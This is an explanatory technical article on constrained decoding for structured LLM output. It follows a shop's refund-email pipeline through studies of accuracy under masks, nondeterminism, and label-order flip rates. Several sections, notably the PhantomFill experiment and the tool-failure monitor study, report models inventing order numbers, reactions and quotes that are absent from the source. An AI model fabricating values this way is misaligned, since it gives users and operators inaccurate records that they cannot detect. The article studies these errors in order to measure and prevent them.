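Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, the most recent of these studies, tested eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters. With the prompt and the format held fixed, masked decoding consistently matched or beat unmasked decoding. They also prove that a mask cannot lower accuracy if the schema permits the correct answer. If *P*(*y*) is the model's own probability for a valid output *y*, masking changes it to

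*P*′(*y*) = *P*(*y*) / (*Z*₁ *Z*₂ … *Z*ₙ)

where *Z*ₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step *t*. No *Z* is greater than 1, so no valid output becomes less likely. In the labelling example, "return" rises from 9% to 10%.

This is consistent with the distortion Park and colleagues found, since conditioning would have raised "return" to 50%. Masking does at least as well as a single unmasked attempt, but it can do much worse than retrying without a mask until a record passes.

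In the proof, every invalid output counts as wrong. That suits the shop, whose software cannot use an invalid record. Someone who wants to know whether the model can still solve the problem will also give credit for a right answer in an invalid record, and a mask can lower that score. It steers the model away from invalid outputs, including those with the right answer, and towards valid ones that may be wrong.

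The choice of scoring probably explains much of the loss that Reddy and colleagues attribute to the mask. Their main results count a reply only if it is both right and valid. By that standard, the largest model scored 47.0% on the same mathematics problems with a prompt alone and 47.6% with the mask, and the two scores also differed by less than four points for each of the other five models. The 23 points that the largest model appeared to lose seem to have been mostly right answers in records that no program could have read. Scoring doesn't explain the whole loss, because on easier school problems the same model fell from 91.1% to 86.4% with the mask even by the strict standard. An ideal mask cannot lower the strict score, so the prompts or the enforced grammar must have differed in some other way.

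*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found the same pattern in three models with fewer than two billion parameters, using 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas.

| Share of replies | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid record | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid record with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

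Enforcing the schema hardly changed the share of usable right answers, but it turned nearly all the visible failures into wrong records that look like any others. Without enforcement, the shop's validator would have caught more than a third of the replies, and the shop would have retried the request or passed the email to a person.

Ray's most striking result is harder to explain. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without schema enforcement, but the share with correct details fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute entry, which the schema permits because it accepts any whole number from 1 upwards.

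The inequality above shows that a mask that blocked only invalid entries could not have caused the 43.5-point loss. If every entry produced without the mask is already valid, the mask has almost nothing to remove. Something else must have changed. The enforced grammar may have been stricter than the schema, about spacing or field order, for example, or the two runs may have differed in their prompts or software. Ray did not isolate the cause, but did find that another small model's accuracy depended on which of two serving programs enforced the same schema.

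### Results on extraction tasks

The shop's work is closer to copying details from a document than to competition mathematics, and constraints often help on such tasks. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or filling in a function call. Validity ranged from 79% to 100% across the models without masking and was 100% for all of them with it. With one of the two masking tools, content accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.99 for a one-billion-parameter model and from 0.87 to 0.94 for the smallest model.

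Masking fully corrected type errors, but errors of understanding remained. On the receipt, two models wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, instead of numbers, and the mask corrected the type without changing the value. Another task needed two function calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without a mask, and the schema accepted a single call. The one-billion-parameter model made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because Chavan's scoring checked only that the text was present. The figures are rough because there were only 14 hand-made tasks, but the division between the two kinds of error is plausible.

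*Lot Machine Multimodal Lot Extraction from Auction Catalogs* (Zinnen, Mund and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 152 pages from German auction catalogues, which contained 1,378 lots. It scored each record from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a manually checked one. Switching from a schema in the prompt to an enforced schema raised Gemini Flash's score from 0.72 to 0.75 and Gemma 4's from 0.74 to 0.77, but lowered InternVL3.5's from 0.71 to 0.69. Two compressed models that ran on the researchers' own hardware produced no valid JSON when the schema was not enforced.

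The constrained runs also left the schema out of the prompt, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of changing the prompt from the effect of adding the mask. The small gains are still good evidence for an archive choosing between the two complete set-ups.

### Reasoning fields and free drafts

If the problem is a lack of room to reason, the simplest remedy is to add a reasoning field before the answer field, because the model writes from left to right. In a small comparison by Ray, with four models and 20 examples per type of task, the models were right 26.8% of the time with only an answer field, 36.5% with a reasoning field as well, and 40.7% when they answered freely and the result was formatted afterwards.

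A reasoning field may not be enough on hard problems. Reddy and colleagues used a mathematics schema that already had a field for the steps, but their models still did better when they wrote an unconstrained draft first and then produced the record with the draft in view. The largest model rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, and the smallest rose from 15.2% to 39.0% on school problems. Lee and colleagues tested a similar procedure in 72 combinations of model, task and format. It significantly improved results in 42 and worsened them in 2. Hidden reasoning before a structured answer, which many current models offer, improved results in 43 but worsened them in 11.

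The second step also introduces errors. In the four models for which Reddy and colleagues report these results, 73% to 84% of correct drafts became correct records, as did at most 3.3% of incorrect drafts. The procedure also takes two calls and roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more efficient, single-reply version in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token that switches the mask on.

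All these drafts bring free text back into a step that the schema had restricted. The final record still conforms, and the payment system still rejects refunds above $50. But the record now depends on a text that can contain anything, and that text may discuss the wrong order or hit its length limit before it reaches an answer. There are too many possible drafts to list, unlike the 20 combinations of label and action. A reasoning field has the same effect on a smaller scale, since it adds free text to an otherwise tightly limited record. The shop can limit the consequences by making sure that no other software acts on the draft or the reasoning field, but it cannot claim that the model only chooses from a short list.

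### Testing the configuration that runs

The argument from structure to competence assumes that when an output fits the schema, each field contains what its name describes. None of these studies found that a schema guarantees this, and several found that enforcing one changes how often it happens. A model's score when it answers in free text, or when the prompt only asks for JSON, is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform when a mask restricts its output. The shop has to test the constrained pipeline itself, with the same prompt, schema, field order and serving software it will use on customers' emails, and with the drafting step if there is one.

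The shop's clerks should check the records against the emails and report the share that are valid and right and the share that are valid but wrong. Ray recommends tracking the second share because no parser or validator will catch those errors. The shop could also run the same emails with the schema requested but not enforced during generation, then validate the output. If that does better, the shop can keep the retries and drop the mask.

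Even a small schema change calls for a new test. When Reddy and colleagues required answers to school mathematics problems to be integers instead of text, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model under the mask fell from 49.4% to 45.9%.

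## Fabricated values when a schema requires an answer the source lacks

Suppose a customer writes, "My kettle arrived cracked and I'd like my money back," without giving an order number. The shop's schema requires one and defines it as five digits. The decoding mask therefore rules out "not given", and the record contains an order number that the customer never wrote. A fabricated value is a concrete value in a field for which the source gives no information.

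The model may copy the digits from a phone number or from an example in the prompt, or make up a plausible number. Checking that the order exists catches only some of these errors. If the shop has used 60,000 of the 100,000 possible numbers, a randomly chosen one matches a real order 60% of the time, and that order is almost always another customer's.

The rest of the record may be fine. The model may choose "Ask the customer for information", which is one of the four permitted actions and the one a good clerk would choose here. But the schema still requires the model to fill in an order number.

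### Field states and two kinds of error

A field in a JSON record can hold a value, hold null (no value), or be absent. An optional field may be absent, and a nullable field may hold null. The two settings are independent, so a field can be both required and nullable, meaning the record must include it but null is acceptable. Forced fabrication comes from required fields that have no escape value, a permitted output indicating that the answer is unknown or absent, such as null or "insufficient evidence".

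JSON Schema does not define what an absent field means. dottxt's documentation suggests using an absent field to mean that nobody asked or that the question does not apply, and null to mean that someone asked and the answer is unknown. In its example, a contact record has an optional nickname and a nullable middle name. A required, nullable field is safer for the shop's order number, because an absent field could also mean that the model skipped it.

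Ferguson and colleagues distinguish two errors in their scoring, omission and fabrication (which they call hallucination).

| | Email gives an order number | Email gives none |
|---|---|---|
| Record has a number | Right or wrong value | Fabrication |
| Record has null or no field | Omission | Correct |

An omitted value takes some staff time or another email to the customer to resolve. A fabricated value is worse because it can lead the shop to refund the wrong order, and nothing in the record shows the error.

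The damage also depends on how often the source lacks the answer. If 5% of emails have no order number and the schema requires one, about 5% of all records will contain a fabricated number. If the action depends on that number, these errors alone would disprove a claim that the system acts correctly on 98% of emails.

### The PhantomFill experiment

In *PhantomFill* (July 2026), Usman gave thirteen models the same question about the same input and changed only the format of the answer. Some inputs were social media posts that showed, for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and the question was how people had reacted. Others were support tickets with details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but with a note that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. Any concrete statement about the replies or the call was therefore a fabrication,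 so a simple program could score the JSON answers. A language model scored the prose answers.

Each model answered in three formats:

- free text of two to four sentences;
- a schema with escape values, "insufficient_evidence" for categories and null for other fields;
- a schema with required fields and no escape values, including a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

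The prompt described the schemas, but no software enforced them, so a model could still refuse by writing prose. The table shows how often each model fabricated an answer about the posts. Most cells have 40 trials, but the two schema cells for Claude Opus have 53.

| Model | Free text | Schema with escape values | Required fields, no escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53) |
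| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused 40 of 40) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 results are the clearest evidence that a format can cause fabrication. The model invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, never when the schema offered escape values, and every time when the schema required an answer and offered none. Even with so few trials, the 95% intervals for free text and the required schema are far apart, with the first no higher than 13% and the second no lower than 91%.

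The evidence is weaker for most of the other models, because they fabricated in every format. Eight of the nine open models and Claude Sonnet fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the schema could not raise their fabrication rates much. Usman's summary that all nine open models ignored the escape option is slightly too strong, since the larger Gemma avoided fabrication in 40% of trials when it had that option.

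Of the three Claude models, the smallest, Haiku, refused the required schema every time, Sonnet usually filled it in, and the largest, Opus, usually refused. Usman concludes that resistance comes from training rather than size. Three models from one company can't establish the cause, but they show that a buyer can't infer this behaviour from a model's size.

Usman then ran five open models with enforced decoding, so they could not refuse in prose. Without escape values, the models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. When the mask allowed "insufficient_evidence" or null in every relevant field, they fabricated in 100%. In about 200 trials with these escape values, no model used one for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. The models used one 12 times, always for the level of controversy. A typical record among those 12 gave the sentiment as positive, listed three themes, quoted a reaction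 that nobody had written, and then reported insufficient evidence about controversy.

Usman interprets this as a refusal to use the escape value when doing so would mean giving up an answer. A simpler explanation is that these five models rarely acknowledged not knowing in any format, even when given a value for it. They had already fabricated in 82% to 100% of their prose answers. GPT-5.5 was honest in prose but was not included in the enforced test, so the experiment does not show how such a model uses escape values under a real mask.

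### Categories, free strings and instructions

On the support tickets with the required schema, GPT-5.5 invented a customer sentiment in all 20 trials, for instance inferring "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 of 20 trials. It never invented a quote, and instead wrote in that field that none was available.

A model can write such a disclaimer in a free string, but not in a field limited to a fixed list of categories or in the shop's order number, which is technically a string but must match a five-digit pattern. The label "other" is not an escape value either, because it means that the email concerns something else, not that its subject is unclear. A disclaimer in a free string can cause a different problem, because software that treats the field as a quotation may publish "no quote available" as the customer's words.

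None of the Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets in any format. Sonnet had invented reactions to the posts in 90% of trials, but it refused to invent a customer's words in all 20 ticket trials, so a shop cannot take a model's good record on one kind of document as evidence about another. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, which shows that the refusals depended on the missing evidence.

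Usman also tested an instruction telling the model not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the free-text task, this cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With the required schema, it made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, which fabricated every time with or without it. Opus avoided fabrication with or without the instruction. The open model Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by returning null in every field, which the schema did not allow and a mask would have blocked. This part of the study had only ten trials per model, but a team that has told its model never to guess should still check that the instruction works after adding a schema.

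*PhantomFill* is the work of one independent researcher, Usman. Its main comparisons have 20 to 53 trials per cell, and its items are synthetic, in English and on two subjects. Usman reached the commercial models through command-line tools that may add their own instructions. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and no other group seems to have repeated the experiment. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to what a business would see today. The finding that a format can turn an honest answer into a fabricated one is more reliable, because GPT-5.5's result was so lopsided and recurred on both subjects.

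### Refusals that look like outages

Haiku and Opus often avoided fabrication by writing prose instead of the JSON the prompt asked for. Haiku explained why it could not fill in the fields honestly. That is the best answer available for a human reader, but the shop's software requires a record, and a reply it can't parse looks the same as one garbled by a technical fault. Staff would see more errors but couldn't tell that a missing order number had caused them. Usman calls this drawback the refusal tax.

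Validate-and-retry could make things worse, because the software would treat the refusal as a formatting mistake and ask again. If the model complied on the third attempt, the shop would receive a valid record with a fabricated value, and the two earlier refusals would appear only in the logs.

Opus refused in a better way on the tickets, returning JSON in its own format with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. The shop's validator would reject that too, but the shop can change the schema to permit either a complete record or a short refusal with a reason. A refusal would then be schema-valid, and ordinary software could pass the email to a person. GPT-5.5 with escape values was the only set-up in Usman's main comparison that neither fabricated values nor broke the format.

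### What benchmarks show about blank fields

Many benchmarks of structured output cannot measure fabrication, because every field in them has an answer. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting recordings, all converted to text first. On the Wikipedia passages, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's records were valid, but only 82.5% of its values were right, and 48.6% of its records had every value right. The best model for each source got 83.0% of values right on the passages, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings. The scoring is strict, so "United States" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "American".

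These are mostly errors about information that the source does contain. In one meeting, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35". In a test of three models on the 115 meetings, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. In *SO-Bench*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for images. The strongest models followed the schema more than 95% of the time but got at most about 19% of records fully right.

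In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) come closest to the shop's task, using 995 synthetic emails such as support requests and sick-leave notices. They generated each email from a complete record, then checked that it mentioned every value. To compare prompting strategies, they deducted one point for a deviating value, two for a missing value and 15 for a failed output. They penalized missing values more than deviating ones because, they reasoned, someone has to supply the missing information later. That makes sense when every answer is in the email, but under this scoring even a wrong guess loses fewer points than a blank. A shop that used this scoring to choose a prompt could end up with the one that produces the most fabricated order numbers.

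Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) do include blank fields in their benchmark for business documents, which is also called *ExtractBench* but is unrelated to the one from February. It covers 370 documents of 67 types, and the instructions tell models to return null for anything a document does not contain. A correct null earns credit, and an invented value counts as an error. A field missing from the output counts as null, but a document for which a system returns nothing scores zero, so here too the score does not distinguish a refusal from a failure.

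Zhang and colleagues call inventing values for blank fields the characteristic error on dense forms. In one example, a commercial extraction service copied the status of a medical claim into a blank status field on the line below. The benchmark's overall scores combine such errors with misread and missing values, so they do not show how often each system fabricates. The benchmark comes from LlamaIndex, whose own product ranks first.

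In *RxScribe Bench* (September 2026), Somil, Saini and colleagues report a separate rate and test newer models than Usman's. They gave four models 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics, three times each, with a schema to fill in. Two annotators had marked each field as clear, hard to read or missing.

| Model | Absent fields filled in | Hard-to-read fields left blank | Clear fields left blank |
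|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7% | 22% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9% | 24% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17% | 19% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 20% | 11% |

Fabrication was far less common on these real documents than in *PhantomFill*, but still far from negligible, even though the models could leave a field blank. The two models that attempted the most hard-to-read fields also invented the most values, so a developer who pushes a model to leave fewer fields blank may get more fabrications. The ranking also differs from Usman's, where an earlier Opus resisted fabricating values and an earlier GPT did not. The tasks and model versions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the ranking in one study could not have been predicted from the other.

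Fields that require inference need particular care. The prescription schema had a field for each drug's active ingredient, although prescriptions usually give only a brand name. Wrong ingredients made up most of the fabrications in the most dangerous category, ahead of wholly invented drugs.

### Escape values and status fields

The easiest remedy is to allow an escape value in every required field. This cut GPT-5.5's fabrication rate from 100% to 0%, but barely changed the rate for most open models. Suppose that, with this option, the shop's model returns null for 90% of emails without an order number and wrongly returns null for 1% of emails with one. If 5% of emails lack a number, 0.5% of all records will contain a fabricated number and about 1% will omit a real one. The omissions go to a person, so this is a large improvement on fabricating numbers in 5% of records. The shop has to measure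 both rates on a test set that includes emails with missing details.

A mask that permits an escape value can still make a model use it less often. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) gave three small models 200 requests, each once with ten tools that included a suitable one and once with ten that did not. The models could always answer "None". When no tool was suitable, the smallest model answered "None" to 65.0% of the English requests if it wrote freely, and to 35.5% if a mask limited it to the tool names and "None". Across the three models and two languages, the mask significantly lowered the rate of correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations and significantly raised it in none.

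When a tool was suitable, enforcement raised accuracy in all six cases, so it seems to have made the models more likely to name a tool. Part of the lost abstention came from stopping the answer after one line rather than from blocking tokens. The loss was smaller for the largest model, at 8.8 points in English and none in Korean. All three models have at most four billion parameters, and the effect on a large commercial model could be quite different.

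Another option is a status field. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a format in which each record begins with a decision, "answer" or "abstain", followed by the answer. A status field works for any type of data and can give a reason, such as "not stated" or "illegible". It should come before the value, because the model can't remove an order number it has already written. The shop's validator should reject records that combine "abstain" with a number. But the model still decides whether to abstain, and as the paper's title indicates, the small models it studied do this badly when the context is misleading.

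### Checking values against the source

Some checks can catch an invented value even when the model does not report that the value is missing. The shop could add a field for the passage of the email that contains the order number. Ordinary code would check that the passage appears word for word in the email and that the number appears in the passage. If either check failed, the code would replace the number with null and pass the email to a person. An invented number would fail unless the same digits happened to appear in the email.

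The check still doesn't show which of two order numbers in the same email is correct. Categories are harder to check, because a model can label a customer "frustrated" and accurately quote "priority: high" as evidence, even though the quote doesn't show frustration.

The nearest published test concerns agents, which are models that call other software and report the results. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for values that appear in no tool's output or don't match a recalculation. The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% when it used a second language model, and to 13.4% with code alone. Fabrication was much more common when a tool had returned only part of the data, and the code checks did not reduce it in those cases. The kettle email is similar because it has enough detail for a plausible record but lacks the one detail that identifies the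 order.

Evidence is harder to check in a scanned document, where the system has to point to a place on the page, than in a plain-text email, where a simple text search is enough. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the best system scored 84.9% for giving the right value and pointing to the right page, but only 46.4% for giving the right value and pointing to the right words. The general-purpose models and coding agents did not return locations by default.

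The shop can also check whether a value is present before asking for it. If an email contains no five-digit number, code can set the field to null without calling the model. If it contains one or more, a grammar can limit the model to those numbers but should also permit null. For details without a fixed pattern, a separate request could ask the model only whether the email states them. Clerks could easily score the yes-or-no answers, but a model that invents moods might well wrongly answer yes, and there is little evidence on how much this step helps.

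The shop can avoid the problem by not asking the model to write values that other software already holds. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang studied a travel assistant that presented flight data from booking services to users. The model corrupted 11% to 13% of the values, for instance by changing times or dropping rows, whether it wrote formatted text, JSON or output under an enforced schema. Sending the flight data straight to the user's screen alongside the model's text removed these errors, because the model no longer had to reproduce the data.

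The shop could do the same with two of its five fields. Once it has a confirmed order number, its database can supply the order date and the amount paid instead of the model. The model still has to supply the label and the action, and searching the email can't confirm either.

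## Whether a fixed label set yields a stable classifier

Constrained decoding ensures that the email's label is one of five: damaged item, late delivery, return, billing question, or other. This makes the system look like an ordinary classifier, but doesn't ensure that it is as stable as one. Assuming that it does treats three properties as one.

Repeatability means the same input always gives the same output. Invariance means the output stays the same when something irrelevant to the task changes, such as the order in which the prompt lists the labels. Accuracy means the output is right. A program that labels every email "other" is repeatable and invariant, but usually wrong.

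The flip rate measures how far a system falls short of invariance. It is the share of predictions that change when something irrelevant changes. It also limits accuracy. If each email has one right label and two versions of a prompt give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. So if the two versions have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, the flip rate *f* satisfies

*f* ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂

If both versions are right 98% of the time, they can disagree on at most 4% of emails. The shop can therefore run a few hundred emails through both versions and count the disagreements before a clerk checks any labels. If the versions disagree on 10% of emails, their average error rate is at least 5%.

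### Why temperature zero is not repeatable on shared servers

At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer, but commercial services still give varying answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

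The same input can get different scores mainly because a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip groups its additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the shop's email could get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight. Another common explanation is that the chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab considers this mostly wrong, since a chip that repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times gets identical results.

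*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these differences can change a label only when the top two scores are very close, as they might be for an email about a kettle that arrived both late and cracked. A fixed label set helps because tiny score changes have no effect unless they change which label ranks first. Longer answers are more vulnerable, since a rounding difference in an early token can lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The shop would therefore lose some of its protection if it put a reasoning field before the label.

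In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. These problems need worked answers.

### What batch-invariant inference fixes

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

*y* = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*)

where *x* is the prompt, *s* the random seed, *M* the model, *D* the deployment (including the serving software and the chips), *T* a set of fixed serving settings, and *B* the state of the batch. Inference is batch-invariant if replacing *B* with any other batch state leaves *y* identical to the last bit.

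Thinking Machines Lab rewrites the three kinds of operation that involve long sums so that each always adds in the same order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a widely used serving program. The serving program also chooses between versions of the operations according to the batch, so fixing the operations alone is not enough. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduler and the memory of earlier text can change what the operations receive, so determinism has to hold across the whole system.

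The drawback has been speed. *LLM-42* (2026) describes batch invariance as a fixed overhead on every request and suggests that this may be why operators mostly confine it to debugging and verification. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. Their own system, Detent, fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of operation, and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. With so small a slowdown, an organization that runs its own model has little reason to forgo determinism, though one that rents a model is limited to what the supplier offers.

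The guarantee covers only changes in *B*. A new chip or software version changes *D*, which may change the answers. A batch-invariant system can also give the same wrong label every time.

### How a label gets its score

Software can get a label from a language model in two ways. It can let the model write and then search the text for a label, or it can read the next-token probabilities, keep only those for label tokens, and renormalise them, as a mask does, to give each label a score. Scoring is simplest when each label is a single token, so developers often use codes such as A to E and explain them in the prompt.

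Renormalising over the labels hides their original probabilities. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, found that with vague prompts the labels often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, far below those of irrelevant tokens. They describe choices between such small values as more or less random, but their own results don't fully support this. When the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 sorted news articles into four topics, the labels had a combined probability of about 0.06% under vague prompts, yet the model still got well over 60% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Low label probabilities are better treated as a warning sign, because prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities also tended to be more accurate for this model, with a correlation of 0.76.

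The order and wording of the labels affect the scores because the list is part of the prompt. An ordinary classifier has a numbered output for each category and never processes the category's name. A language model computes every probability from the whole sequence of tokens, including their positions. The probability of "A" depends on the email, the meaning the prompt gives "A", how often "A" followed similar text in training, and where "A" appears in the list. Training can reduce the effect of order, but the architecture does not guarantee its removal.

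### Reversing the labels

Researchers have known about this sensitivity for years. According to *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Zhao and colleagues reported in 2021 shifts of up to 30% from small changes to prompts, and Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 differences of up to 76 points from formatting. Those models are obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

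Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten commercial and open models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, with 25 worked examples in the prompt. In one run, 1 meant "very negative" and 5 "very positive". In the other, they reversed the scale in both the instructions and the examples. At temperature zero, the reversal changed between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of the ratings. Moving the examples after the sentence, or splitting them around it, often had a larger effect. Between them, these two changes altered 61.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings, and putting all the examples last lowered its accuracy by 26 points.

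Wang and colleagues assume that temperature zero is deterministic and attribute every change to the prompt. But they reached the models through a gateway that chooses among hosting companies, so some of the changes may have been server noise. Their second experiment is more convincing because it measures noise by running the same prompt twice at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same rating both times for all 200 sentences, yet changed 10.5% of its ratings when the scale was reversed. For six of the ten models, reversal changed significantly more ratings than repetition did. The other four were noisier, with 7.5% to 16% of ratings changing on repetition alone.

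Wang and colleagues then varied the prompt for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on five datasets. The largest change came from replacing the numbers with words such as "very negative". Accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but the label-order flip rate rose by 59.5 points, from about 13% to 72%.

That is too high to be ordinary instability, because the datasets have two, two, three, five and five categories, and two programs guessing at random would disagree about 65% of the time. A higher rate suggests that something systematically reversed the answers, possibly the test itself. When the researchers reversed the scale, they also reversed the labels on the examples and scored answers by their position in the list. This is consistent with numbers, because a positive review marked 4 is now marked 2, and 2 now means "positive". With words, the same steps could pair a glowing review with "very negative", or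 count an unchanged answer of "positive" as a flip. Part of the 59.5 points may therefore be an artefact, so the figure is weak evidence against using words as labels. The results for other codes are easier to interpret. Letters raised the flip rate by 3.3 points and accuracy by 2.2, while neutral names such as "Option_1" raised the flip rate by 0.5 points and accuracy by 6.5.

Using fewer categories was the only change that consistently improved both accuracy and stability. Merging five categories into three raised accuracy by 25 points and lowered the label-order flip rate by 16. Some of this improvement is automatic, since a model can no longer confuse "negative" with "very negative" once they are one category. Still, the shop could merge any two labels it handles the same way.

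### Errors that change direction

A flip rate does not show which errors replace which. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as content moderators on seven public collections of about 200 items each, with roughly half the items harmful. The models chose option A to flag an item or option B to leave it. For four small open models and three of the collections, Hu also swapped the two letters.

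The swap reversed the direction of the errors in 4 of the 12 combinations. These all involved two models, which changed in opposite ways.

| Model and collection | False alarms, original | Misses, original | False alarms, swapped | Misses, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, moral judgments | 26% | 6% | 4% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, adversarial prompts | 25% | 12% | 6% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B, moral judgments | 3% | 80% | 73% | 2% |
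| OLMo-2-7B, adversarial prompts | 5% | 33% | 31% | 9% |

OLMo's results on moral judgments show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. The model was right roughly 60% of the time with either assignment of letters to labels, but it missed most of the harmful items with one and flagged most of the harmless items with the other. The other two models kept erring in the same direction after the letters were swapped, although Llama-3.1-8B's false alarm rate on one collection fell from 97% to 33%. Rewording the policy without swapping the letters preserved the direction of error in 11 of the 12 combinations.

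Hu also repeated the original test with three random seeds and found almost no variation, so a developer who checked only repeatability would have missed the problem. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and a current commercial model would probably do better. The shop should still count its errors by type, because refunding people who only asked about an invoice costs more than having a clerk handle a few messages about cracked kettles.

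### Vague prompts and stray characters

Pecher and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from poor prompts. Many studies reuse a prompt style from 2020 that gives the text and a cue such as "Sentiment:", without describing the task or listing the possible answers. Pecher and colleagues compared ten such prompts with ten specific ones for each of three tasks, using base and instruction-trained versions of three LLaMA models.

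Specific prompts often helped a great deal. On multiple-choice questions, the base version of LLaMA-3.1 averaged 43.6% with vague prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the ten prompts. With specific prompts it averaged 57.0%, and the deviation fell to 0.6. On the news task, however, the base version of LLaMA-2 averaged 60% with vague prompts and 49% with specific ones. Adding two examples per category was the most consistent remedy. On film reviews with vague prompts, it raised the instruction-trained LLaMA-3.1 from 84.8% to 95.1% and cut the deviation from 4.0 to 0.4. But the order of the examples also matters. Reordering them changed 10% to 33% of the ratings in the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested.

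The same experiments contain good evidence for closed label sets. When the base LLaMA-3.1 wrote freely in response to vague prompts about film reviews, the software found the right label in only 4% of its replies. When the software instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, the model was right 69% of the time on the same prompts. With specific prompts, comparing labels raised accuracy from 73% to 85% and reduced the deviation from 21 points to 4. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from replies that contained no usable label, and restricting the answer removed it.

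Choudhari, McIlwraith and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Smart, Pay Less*, classified tours for the travel company Viator, with 12 to 23 labels per destination. They compared four methods of writing prompts automatically and listed the labels with hyphens, numbers or letters. The formatting noticeably affected only the method whose prompts listed the labels without defining them, which fits the argument about vague prompts. Those prompts told the model to ignore the labels' positions, but that instruction evidently did not make up for the missing definitions.

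Even so, some sensitivity comes from formatting rather than missing instructions. Su and colleagues kept the questions and examples fixed and changed only the character separating the examples, trying 30 characters. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and 16 for a model with 70 billion. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average was 69.3%, so the low score was an outlier, but a developer who chose a question mark would have got it. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' queries by intent, Llama-3.1-8B ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. The researchers had replaced the category names with codes, so the model had to learn each category from the examples alone. Naming the separator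 in the prompt raised average scores by 1.5 to 27.9 points across models and tests.

### What freezing the prompt does and does not fix

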